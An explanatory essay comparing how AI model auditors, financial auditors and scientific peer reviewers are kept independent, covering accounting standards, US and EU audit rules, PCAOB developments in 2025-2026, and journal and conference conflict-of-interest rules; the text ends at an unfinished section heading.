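# The independence of AI auditors compared with financial auditing and scientific review

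## What an independent audit is

In an independent audit, a person or firm with no stake in the result checks an organisation's claims about itself and reports to the outsiders who rely on those claims. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm examines a company's accounts every year and tells investors whether the figures give a fair picture. Science has a looser arrangement, peer review, in which researchers read one another's work before a journal publishes it. More recently, outside organisations have begun to test the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI, and to examine those companies' safety claims.

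The people who make a set of accounts, an experiment or an AI model know the most about it, but they usually want a good verdict. An outsider who gets close enough to check their work tends to form ties with them, such as a fee, a working friendship or borrowed tools. Accountants have spent about a century working out which ties matter, and most of the vocabulary for describing independence comes from accounting.

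### The claim, the checker and the reader

Accountants use "assurance" to mean a checker's reasoned statement to outside readers about whether a claim meets stated criteria. For claims about anything other than past financial results, the international standard is ISAE 3000, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issued locally as *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014). Every engagement under it has at least three parties: the "responsible party", or auditee, who is responsible for what is being examined; the practitioner, who examines it; and the intended users, who base decisions on the practitioner's conclusion.

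The standard forbids the checker to be the auditee, a user of the report, or the party that commissions the work. The auditee may commission the work, and may be one of the report's users if it is not the only one. The formal definition of assurance therefore allows the client-pays model, in which the auditee chooses and pays its own checker, as happens in most company audits. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), notes that users can hire the checker instead. It advises checkers to refuse work for unknown users unless they can at least describe a typical one, because without a definable group such as "investors" they may be unable to tell which criteria suit those users. This is a problem for AI because the users of a safety audit might be business customers, insurers, a regulator or the whole public, and each would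 want a different question answered.

Readers of a company's report usually cannot check it themselves. A small shareholder has no right to enter a warehouse and count the stock, and the business could not operate if thousands of shareholders did so. For AI, the obstacles are partly technical. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that greater openness would not be enough, since many of the relevant details take an expert to interpret and are confidential for good reason (a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to break it). Developers also use some models only inside the company, where tests of public products cannot reach them. So developers have the access to make well-informed statements about their models but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often lack the access to judge the risk. Several of the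 paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the auditing they propose, but this problem of access and independence is hard to dispute.

An independent audit gives someone outside an organization the access needed to examine it. The reader then trusts the auditor instead of the organization, which is an improvement only if the auditor is more trustworthy.

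Auditors also offer different levels of assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives "reasonable" assurance has done enough work to state an opinion outright. One who gives "limited" assurance has done less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was materially wrong. Whatever its title, a report that testers had two weeks with a model and found no dangerous ability is much nearer to limited assurance.

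### Audit and the words around it

People who write about AI use "audit", "evaluation" and "verification" loosely. Brundage and colleagues offer useful definitions. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation is broader and includes any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. A tester who gives a model two hundred hacking puzzles and counts how many it solves has evaluated it, even if nobody had made a claim about the model beforehand.

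An audit uses both activities to reach a verdict. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure readers that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. One example is the annual audit of a listed company. *Auditing Standard 14* of the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, requires the auditor to judge whether the financial statements are fair "in all material respects" and to weigh all the relevant evidence, whether it supports or contradicts the company's account. For AI, Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information, which would exclude much of what is now called by that name.

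In certification, an outside body checks an organisation or product against a published standard and attests, usually for a fixed period, that it conforms. A company might obtain a certificate that its procedures for managing AI meet the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A customer would learn from it that the procedures exist, but very little about whether a particular model is safe.

Internal auditors are employees of the organization they audit. A bank's internal auditors might visit branches to see whether staff follow the lending rules, then report to the board. They know the business and can look anywhere, but the bank pays their salaries and decides their promotions. In peer review, by contrast, the author neither chooses nor pays the reviewers. When a journal receives a paper on a drug trial, its editor picks two or three researchers to read it and advise on publication. But they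 generally judge the manuscript without repeating the trial, and they learned their methods in the same field as the author.

Much outside work for AI developers does not fit any of these terms. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts this work by purpose. An assessor may confirm the developer's own testing by rerunning it or reviewing the method and reasoning, test the safety claims with methods of its own choosing, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Accountants have a counterpart for each. Under ISAE 3000, checking someone else's measurement is an attestation engagement, and making the measurement oneself is a direct engagement. Supplying staff looks more like consulting, which the standard does not count as assurance. A reader who learns only that "third parties tested the model" cannot tell which of these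 took place.

### Independence, and five ways to lose it

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) divides independence into two parts in its international ethics code for the accountancy profession. Independence of mind, which researchers usually call independence in fact, is a state of mind that lets the auditor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. This imagined third party need not be an accountant, but understands the subject and weighs all the facts the auditor knew or should have known.

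Financial auditing requires independence in appearance as well as independence of mind because nobody can inspect what an auditor is thinking. An auditor who owns shares in a client may be scrupulously fair, and one with no ties to the client may be lazy or timid, but rules can restrict share ownership because it can be checked.

IESBA groups what can go wrong into five threats. The examples in the table are illustrations, not reported events.

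| Threat | What may happen | In financial auditing | In AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the checker's judgement | An audit partner owns shares in the client | An evaluation firm gets most of its income from one developer |
| Self-review | The checker does not fairly judge work it helped to produce | A firm designs a client's accounting controls and later audits them | An evaluator writes a developer's safety tests, then audits the developer's testing |
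| Advocacy | The checker promotes the auditee's position until its own objectivity suffers | A firm argues a client's side in a tax dispute while auditing its accounts | An evaluator speaks for a developer before lawmakers while auditing its model |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the checker too sympathetic or too accepting | The same partner signs off the accounts for fifteen years | Auditors spend years working beside former colleagues in the developer's safety team |
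| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the checker from acting objectively | A finance director threatens to change auditors over a disputed figure | A developer hints that a critical report will end early access to new models |

One circumstance can create several threats. An auditor who finds a threat above an acceptable level must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or turn down the work. Laws in many countries also ban particular ties outright.

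An AI developer can intimidate an auditor without making a threat if it controls something the auditor needs to do the work. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant access to non-public information mostly through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the audit. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on third-party AI audits, draws a related warning from earlier audit regimes, in which auditees could decide whether to share findings or keep them under a nondisclosure agreement.

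Self-review, in which auditors assess their own work, also threatens independence. ICAEW warns auditors about "readiness reviews", in which a firm advises a client on how to prepare for an audit and then carries out the audit itself. It recommends that the firm avoid designing the controls, and that it criticise drafts but not write them. AI evaluators who supply a developer with extra expertise and later give an independent opinion are in much the same position, and the shortage of qualified people in the field probably makes it tempting to do both.

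### Separate people, separate tools

All five threats concern people, money and relationships. An auditor free of all five could still miss a fault because it used the same flawed instrument as the auditee.

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written in the early 1990s by a committee studying the Space Shuttle's flight software, describes three ways in which a checking team can be independent. Two of these are managerial and financial independence. A team is managerially independent if it belongs to an outside organisation and decides for itself what to test, how and when. It is financially independent if someone other than the developer controls its budget. Together, these two amount to organisational independence, which means that the auditor does not depend on the auditee for appointment, pay, reporting line, career or access.

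The committee's remaining dimension was technical independence. The team should consist of people who took no part in the development, form its own understanding of the problem, and use its own test tools. Where a separate tool is impractical, as with a compiler, the committee wanted the checkers to run extra tests on the shared one in case it hid errors in the software being checked. The sense of technical independence that matters most for AI is freedom from shared models, data, tools and methods whose faults would affect both the developer's work and the audit. NASA has since reported that problems in major projects such as the Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on them. It credits new tools and new perspectives with finding such problems, though it also uses its handbook to make the case for its own checking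 programme.

A checker can be independent in one of these dimensions but not in another. One NASA safety office was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the director of the space centre, but part of its money came from that programme. The committee also described "embedded" checkers, who report to the same managers as the developers and share their checklists and meetings. It thought such a team "can only barely be thought of as independent" and was liable to approve faulty group decisions without noticing. However, the Air Force told the committee that the further its checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them.

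The technical problem is worse in AI auditing because auditors increasingly use AI models to do the checking. If an auditor grades a developer's model with another model from the same family, the two may share blind spots, and the auditor can't distinguish a fault that both overlook from the absence of a fault. IESBA's code for accountants requires judgement free of "undue reliance on" technology and warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Those provisions address accountants who trust a tool too much, but they don't address tools that have the same defects as the thing they inspect.

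### Who could have changed the evidence

Even an auditor with its own tools and no ties to the auditee often has to rely on evidence the auditee supplied. Financial auditors can check a company's cash balance by writing to its bank. AI auditors frequently have no comparable outside source, because the logs of a model's behaviour usually sit on computers run by the developer or its supplier. They may not even be testing the same model, since the Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessors who replicate a developer's tests may use a "near-identical" version. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the auditee. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

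*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades three kinds of independence separately from 0 to 3: control of the auditor, shared technology, and evidence. For control, self-review scores 0, a separate firm that the auditee pays scores 2, and only an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3. For technology, using the same model and tools as the auditee scores 0, and a score of 3 requires that the two share no learned component. An auditor who cannot find out what the auditee runs on scores at most 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". For evidence, the AI system's own account of itself scores 0, ordinary provider logs score 1, records with cryptographic protection against later alteration score 2, and records with cryptographic protection against fabrication from the start score 3.

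The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor who ran the auditee's model on the auditee's self-reported logs would get 0, however strong its legal mandate. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend taking the lowest grade by arguing that an adversary needs only one weak point to obtain an undeserved good opinion. The rule seems too blunt for ordinary mistakes. In their numerical model, whose parameters they chose rather than measured, an internal team using the auditee's model family finds on average 3% of the faults the auditee missed. An outside firm using the same family with better-protected records finds 29%, but both get an overall grade of 0. The three separate grades are more informative than their minimum, but they still leave something out, because a record that is impossible to forge may cover only the first half of a test.

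### What each kind of evidence can show

How far any of these ties distorts a judgement is an empirical question, and each method of studying it gives only part of the answer. Researchers can use theory to work out what follows if an auditor loses income by reporting a fault, or if two checkers share a blind spot, but not how large either effect is. They can measure the size in experiments, where assigning the tie at random lets them know what caused the difference, though the task is usually small and artificial, with little at stake. Large records of financial audits and published studies come from real work, but companies choose their auditors, so a firm with close ties to its client may differ from other firms in many other ways. *Auditor Independence in Fact*, a review of research on financial auditors, describes the findings from experiments and archives as mixed. Accounts of AI audits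 in practice show what access auditors actually got, though often the auditor or the developer wrote them. A single case can show that a safeguard failed once, but not how often safeguards fail.

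## How financial auditing is kept independent

Most American rules on auditor independence are in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* and Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron collapsed. Rule 2-01 sets out the ties that disqualify an auditor. The European Union sets stricter limits than either on how long an audit firm can keep a client and how much else it can sell to that client.

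### Four separate jobs

An American listed company prepares its own accounts. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards the accounts must follow, and an audit firm checks the accounts against them. The PCAOB writes the standards for auditors' work and inspects the audit firms. The SEC oversees all of this.

Keeping companies and their auditors from writing accounting standards guards against a kind of self-review. A company that wrote its own standards could pass any audit, and audit firms that wrote them could make them lenient for their clients. *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, therefore requires that most members of the accounting standard setter's governing body have had no association with an audit firm for at least two years. The PCAOB has five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be present or former certified public accountants.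 If an accountant chairs the board, they must not have practiced for at least five years. Members may take no money from an audit firm except a fixed pension.

Neither body depends on the goodwill of the people it regulates for its income. Both draw on a levy that listed companies pay in proportion to their market value:

company's share of the levy = company's average market value over the past year ÷ total average market value of all listed companies that pay

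Public companies pay a levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in proportion to their market value. A company that makes up 0.5% of the total market value pays 0.5% of the levy, whatever it thinks of the PCAOB. Audit firms pay only fees that cover the cost of processing their registrations and annual reports. The PCAOB does not profit from fining a firm, because Congress assigned the fines to scholarships for accounting students.

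The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, but it depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Congress tried to limit that control by letting the SEC remove members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 2010, so the SEC can now remove them at will.

### The committee that hires the auditor

A finance director who can dismiss the auditor can use that threat to win disputes about the accounts. Congress took that power away from managers and gave it to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company or have other affiliations with it. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. This mainly protects auditors from intimidation. A separate provision makes it unlawful for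 officers and directors to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading.

The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management and which one the auditor preferred. This makes it harder for the auditor and management to settle a dispute privately.

An audit committee gives the auditor someone more sympathetic than the finance director to take difficult findings to, which is a real improvement. But the committee is still part of the company being audited. Its members sit on the same board as the chief executive, and the company still pays the auditor.

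### The four principles of Rule 2-01

Rule 2-01, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, starts with four questions about any service or relationship between an auditor and a client:

- Does it give them a shared or conflicting interest?
- Does it put the auditor in the position of auditing its own work?
- Does it make the auditor act as the client's management or employee?
- Does it make the auditor an advocate for the client?

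Three of these match the threats of self-interest, self-review and advocacy in the accountants' international code. The code has no exact equivalent of the question about management, though an auditor who has made a client's decisions will later have to judge the results. The code also lists familiarity and intimidation, which are not among the four, and American law handles them mostly through partner rotation and the audit committee.

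A general standard underlies the four questions. The SEC will not treat an auditor as independent if the auditor is not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor is not. The standard covers both independence in fact and independence in appearance. TXCPA, the Texas accountants' society, noted in *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) that the SEC's latest amendments changed several of the detailed rules but left this standard untouched.

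The detailed independence rules strictly limit auditors' financial ties to clients. The audit firm, the people covered because of their connection to the audit, and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client. A person who inherits shares has 30 days to get rid of them. An auditor may keep a mortgage from a client bank if the loan predates the audit work, but may not owe the bank more than $10,000 in consumer debt. These rules apply without any proof that the money influenced the audit.

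### Limits on services, partners and job changes

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans an audit firm from selling certain services to a company while auditing it. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work and outsourced internal audit, all of which could leave the firm auditing its own work. They also include management functions, investment banking and legal services, where the firm might make the client's decisions or argue its case.

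A firm may sell other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells investors. Work that nobody recognised at the time as a non-audit service does not need advance approval if it comes to no more than 5% of what the company pays the firm that year and the committee approves it before the audit ends.

Partner rotation limits how familiar auditors become with the company they audit. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each step down after five consecutive years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. In 2002 Congress considered making companies change firms as well, but ordered only a study.

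The cooling-off period covers auditors who go to work for a client. An accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit at that firm within the previous year. Without this rule, an auditor hoping for a job with the client would have a reason to please it. The remaining auditors might also find it awkward to challenge someone who was recently their boss.

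In the European Union, Regulation 537/2014 applies to listed companies, banks and insurers. It makes them change audit firms, and it limits fees directly.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead audit partner | Five years | Seven years |
| Audit firm | No limit | Ten years; a member state may allow 20 with a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Fees for permitted other services | No cap, but the audit committee must approve the work | After three years of such work, no more than 70% of the average audit fee over the past three years |
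| Dependence on one client | No fixed threshold in Rule 2-01 | If one client supplies over 15% of the firm's fees for three years running, the firm must disclose this to the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards |

A European audit firm that reaches its maximum term with a client cannot audit that client again for four years. The main appeal of rotating firms is that the replacement has no past opinions to defend. But the new auditors know less about the business, so they depend more on the client's staff to explain it.

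### One firm, judged rule by rule

Suppose an American firm audits a listed manufacturer for $4 million a year and also sells it software advice for $3.5 million a year. In June 2027, the partner who led the audit leaves to become the manufacturer's chief financial officer. The manufacturer's financial year is the calendar year, and it files its annual report each 1 March.

The software advice may be legal, depending on what the software does. If the firm helps choose a program that schedules factory repairs, and the auditors will never need to test its output, the audit committee can approve the work. If the firm designs or installs a system that gathers the data behind the accounts, it breaks Rule 2-01 even if the committee approves. Advice that stops short of design, such as recommending which ledger program to buy, falls between these cases. The SEC would then apply the general standard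 and would probably ask who made the final decision, because a firm that made it for the client would have acted as management.

The size of the software fee breaks no American rule. In the EU, once the firm had sold such services to a comparable company for three years, that company could pay at most 70% of $4 million, or $2.8 million, for them. The contract would exceed that limit by $700,000.

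The partner's move breaks a rule. SEC rules treat the audit of the 2027 accounts as starting on 2 March 2027, the day after the company filed its 2026 report. The firm is no longer independent because the partner led the audit during the year before that date. The firm would also have lost its independence if she had left the audit team in June 2027 and joined the company in March 2028. The audit of the 2028 accounts would have started that month, and she had worked on the team during the year before. She could have taken the job by March 2029, after the company had filed its 2028 report, so a "one-year" cooling-off period can last well over a year.

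Besides waiting, she would have to withdraw any capital she held in the firm and give up any influence over how it is run. Her pension would have to be fixed and fully funded, so that she no longer gained when the firm did well. If she took a more junior accounting job, she would still have to cut these financial ties, but she would not have to wait.

A breach is serious for the client too, because it needs an independent audit and would have to find another firm. Suppose instead that the software only scheduled repairs, the committee approved it, and the partner cut her financial ties and waited until March 2029. Each tie would then pass its own rule, but the firm would still be earning nearly as much from advice as from the audit, and its staff would be checking the work of a woman who had trained some of them. Only the general standard, which covers all the relationships together, could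 rule out that combination, and it depends on someone at the firm or the SEC deciding that a reasonable investor would object.

### Inspection, lawsuits and losing the licence

Rules about auditors' ties to clients do little to make a lazy auditor work harder. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, including audits already the subject of lawsuits. They also assess the firm's quality control, meaning its procedures for supervising its work and monitoring its staff's independence.

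Part of each inspection report is public. Congress let firms keep criticisms of their quality control private if they fix the problems within twelve months. This gives firms a reason to act quickly, but an investor choosing between two audit firms may not learn that one had serious weaknesses last year.

The PCAOB's access to auditors has unusually strong legal backing. If a foreign government prevents the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor for two years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares. The ban applies even if the company did nothing wrong, so the company has a strong reason to find an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect.

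The Act allows fines on a firm of up to $2 million per violation, or $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent (the limits have since risen with inflation). In these more serious cases, the PCAOB can also bar individuals or cancel a firm's registration, which a firm needs to audit listed companies. A barred accountant also cannot work in a listed company's finance department unless the PCAOB or the SEC consents. State authorities license individual accountants, and the SEC will not recognise an accountant who has lost that licence.

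Investors can also sue auditors. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (late 2025) reported that a federal court in Delaware had refused to dismiss a securities fraud claim against the audit firm BDO, and that the SEC had reached a settlement with an auditor that had broken the independence rules. Lawsuits and penalties both give auditors a financial reason not to be lenient. They work slowly, though, because auditors collect fees every year, while a lawsuit usually comes only after investors have lost money.

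### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate left that provision out. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members. George Botic is the only member who remained from the previous board. Logothetis had spent forty years with Ernst & Young, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026).

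The new board has loosened some requirements. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule, adopted in 2024, requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease QC 1000, the standard containing that rule (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the amendments in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

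Other changes affect what outsiders can learn. The PCAOB has restricted the naming of audit clients, but it has also dropped what Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) called a "gag rule" in settled enforcement cases. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB announced plans in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which would leave the people who rely on audits with one fewer office dedicated to them inside the regulator.

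The SEC's independence rules have not changed in this period. *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), a summary by the audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, reports the plans that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, set out in July 2026. SEC staff will update their published answers to common questions, work with the PCAOB on its rules, and then perhaps revise the SEC's rules, with no proposal before 2027. Hohl also expects the PCAOB to rebuild its inspections around firms' quality control, which he said might be tougher on the firms.

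The PCAOB's independence rules may be the first to be eliminated. The PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's standards as a temporary measure more than twenty years ago, and some now conflict with the profession's newer versions. "They don't need their own rules," Hohl said in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to set whatever independence rules are necessary or appropriate, so it would have to conclude that few or no such rules are needed or appropriate.

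Hohl denies that any of this will weaken independence. In June he said that "nothing could be further from the truth", and that private equity investment in audit firms and the spread of AI had made a review necessary (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Enforcement may even become stricter, since the SEC is hiring for a new group that will focus on auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC to Staff New Enforcement Group*. The independence rules are intact so far, but the regulator that inspects firms for compliance has an almost entirely new board and a lighter quality-control standard.

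### Why shared training is not a breach

Auditors and the finance staff they check have often passed the same exams, and many finance directors began their careers at audit firms. Both groups apply the same accounting standards. No independence rule forbids this overlap, though an outsider might find it suspicious.

Rule 2-01 concerns ties between an auditor and a particular client. Cook (1950), speaking for the SEC, told accountants that the most dangerous influences on their judgement were those they did not notice, and that the rules existed mainly to protect the public from this unconscious bias. He thought that even a highly qualified accountant of complete integrity could be affected. A fee or a friendship can produce this bias because, unlike an accountancy exam, it gives the auditor a reason to favour one company.

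Auditors and clients must also use the same accounting rules, because the auditor's job is to decide whether the accounts follow them. An auditor who applied their own definition of revenue would not be doing that job. Auditors can often check facts, such as a bank balance, with someone outside the company.

A fault in the standard itself is harder to catch. If the accounting rules let companies leave a certain kind of debt off the balance sheet, companies will do so and auditors will correctly approve. Congress seems to have had this problem in mind when it restricted the profession's influence over the people who write the rules, by limiting the number of accountants on the PCAOB and keeping audit firms from dominating the accounting standard setter. American law still accepts a shared outlook among the people who apply the rules.

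The independence rules for financial auditors are a poor precedent for AI auditors who share models with developers. Two accountants who use the same definition of revenue can still disagree about whether a sale took place, but two models with the same blind spot may both miss the same problem, and the rules were not written for that. SEC Rule 2-01 allows an audit firm to be an ordinary customer of its client, so an AI auditor that rented a developer's model to grade that same model would not break the rule's ban on business relationships.

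### What the rules leave in place

The fee is the biggest remaining tie between auditors and their clients. Audit committees, bans on certain services and rotation make it less dangerous, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Congress could have funded audits through a levy like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes listed companies pay for a regulator and a standard setter they do not choose. An official would then have had to assign an auditor to each company and set a price for each audit, and audit firms would have depended on that official instead of on their clients.

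Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit nearly all of the largest listed companies, and independence rules narrow the choice further. If one of the four is a company's present auditor, another runs its internal audit and a third is installing its accounting system, only the fourth can take over the audit without first giving up other work. Ho reported that members of one company's board had told Hohl that independence restrictions left them with no choice of auditor. The small number of firms probably also weakens the threat of punishment, because a regulator that closed one would leave thousands of companies looking for an auditor among the other three.

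Brundage and colleagues want to copy parts of this system for AI. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They would also require cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and they call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. The fee problem could easily be worse in AI than in finance because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Under the EU's 15% threshold, an audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients, all paying equal fees, to avoid having to report its dependence on any one of them.

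## How science arranges independent checking

Authors neither choose nor pay their reviewers, so peer review avoids the conflict of interest that financial auditing still has because companies pay their own auditors. But reviewers see less of the evidence than auditors do and seldom face consequences for mistakes. Science depends on other researchers to catch the errors reviewers miss, sometimes years later.

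### From submission to decision

When a paper arrives, an editor either rejects it at once or sends it to a few researchers who know the subject. These reviewers write comments and usually recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. The authors respond, and the editor decides. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* does not require a journal to send every paper out for review or to take the reviewers' advice, and it makes the editor responsible for everything the journal publishes. Reviewers therefore advise the editor, whereas a financial auditor signs an opinion for investors to read.

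Journals differ in whether authors and reviewers know each other's identities. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review neither side knows, and in open review both do. Hiding the reviewers' names protects them from intimidation, since a young researcher may have to criticise someone who could later decide on her job application. It also prevents readers from judging whether the reviewers were independent. A company's shareholders know which firm audited the accounts and what it was paid, but when peer review is anonymous, only the journal's editor knows who the reviewers were.

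### Friends and rivals

*Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, tells researchers to decline a review if they work at the same institution as any author, or if they have recently (for example, within three years) been an author's mentor, student, close collaborator or partner on a grant. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, counts shared employers and co-authorship from the past three years as conflicts, but sets no time limit on the tie between a doctoral student and supervisor. A researcher who finished a doctorate under an author four years ago and has not worked with her since could review her paper for a journal that follows COPE, but not for NeurIPS.

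Three years is longer than the one-year cooling-off period for American auditors, but enforcement is much weaker because the system depends mostly on people declaring their own interests. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors, reviewers and editors to disclose ties that might bias them. Reviewers and editors should withdraw from any paper where they have a conflict. NeurIPS also uses researchers' public career histories to keep papers away from conflicted reviewers, but its organisers admit that a few reviewers have colluded with authors by bidding deceptively for their papers.

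The accountants' five threats to independence are mostly reasons an auditor might be too lenient with a client. A scientific reviewer can also be too harsh, because she and the author may be competing for the same discovery or grant. ICMJE therefore counts rivalry, academic competition and intellectual beliefs among the interests that can bias a review. COPE warns reviewers against unfair criticism of competitors and deliberate delay, and tells them to decline to review a manuscript very similar to one they are preparing. Rivalry can also make a review more thorough, because a competitor has a reason to look hard for faults. Few audit firms have a comparable reason to embarrass a client.

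None of these rules disqualifies a reviewer for using the same software, data or experimental methods as the author. Editors look for people who know those methods, because someone who has never used them may not understand the paper.

### Compared with a financial audit

Replication, in which another laboratory repeats a study, is a separate kind of check from peer review.

| | Audit of a US listed company | Peer review | Replication |
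|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The company's audit committee | The editor or conference organisers | The new laboratory chooses which study to repeat |
| Who pays? | The company | Usually nobody | A research funder or the laboratory's own institution |
| What evidence does the checker see? | Company records and confirmations from outsiders such as banks | The manuscript, and sometimes data and code | New data that the laboratory collects |
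| Who answers for a missed fault? | The audit firm, which risks fines, lawsuits and loss of registration | The editor, while reviewers rarely face a penalty | The new laboratory, which risks its reputation |
| Who inspects the checkers? | The PCAOB | The editor reads the reviews, but no regulator inspects them | Other researchers, if they take an interest |

Reviewers are often junior and unpaid. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work. Reviewers may not look at much besides the paper itself. NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplementary material, and its review form lets them score a paper while stating that they did not carefully check the mathematics. Some medical journals ask an independent statistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the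 paper, but others only ask the authors whether outsiders can have the data. COPE tells reviewers who suspect misconduct to contact the editor and not to investigate on their own, whereas an auditor who suspects fraud has to gather more evidence.

Large machine-learning conferences, unlike most journals, can punish careless reviewers because many of them also submit papers. NeurIPS withholds the reviews of a reviewer's own paper until she has finished reviewing other people's, and it may reject her paper if she is grossly negligent.

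Journals don't need a license either. ICMJE warns of "predatory" journals that accept almost every paper, charge authors a fee and falsely claim to review the work. Some also falsely claim to follow ICMJE's recommendations. Authors pay these journals much as companies pay their auditors, but no equivalent of the PCAOB oversees the journals.

A financial auditor is a certified firm that has broad access to a company's records and is held responsible for its opinion. In science, a few reviewers with little accountability read a paper before publication, and afterwards anyone with the skill and money can test its claims. A weakness of this system is that nobody has a duty to test them. Most papers attract no attempts to repeat their results, though an important claim may attract dozens.

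### Committing to a plan, and sharing the data

Some checks begin before a paper exists. In trial registration, researchers enter a medical trial in a public registry before enrolling the first patient, and state which result they will treat as the main one. Suppose they register deaths as the main outcome of a heart drug trial, find no effect, and then publish a paper about a small improvement in blood pressure. Anyone can compare the paper with the registry and see that the outcome changed. Since January 2026, ICMJE (2026) has asked researchers who use a registry not approved by the World Health Organization to also register in an approved one.

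A registered report goes further, because reviewers judge the study before any results exist. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers later check that the authors followed it and that the conclusions fit the data. This prevents the journal from favouring exciting results and lets reviewers correct a bad design before the study is carried out. The format creates a small self-review threat, since a reviewer who suggested changes to the design may later have to judge how well it worked.

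*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists' predictions are right 96% of the time.

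Data sharing lets outsiders rerun an analysis or try a different one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expects researchers to keep their primary data for at least ten years and encourages them to put it in a repository. Under its 2026 revision, when academics write a paper with people outside academia, such as a drug company's staff, at least one of the academic authors should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Rerunning the analysis can expose a wrong calculation, but if a faulty thermometer produced the data, the reanalysis will contain the same measurement errors.

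### When every laboratory has the same tool

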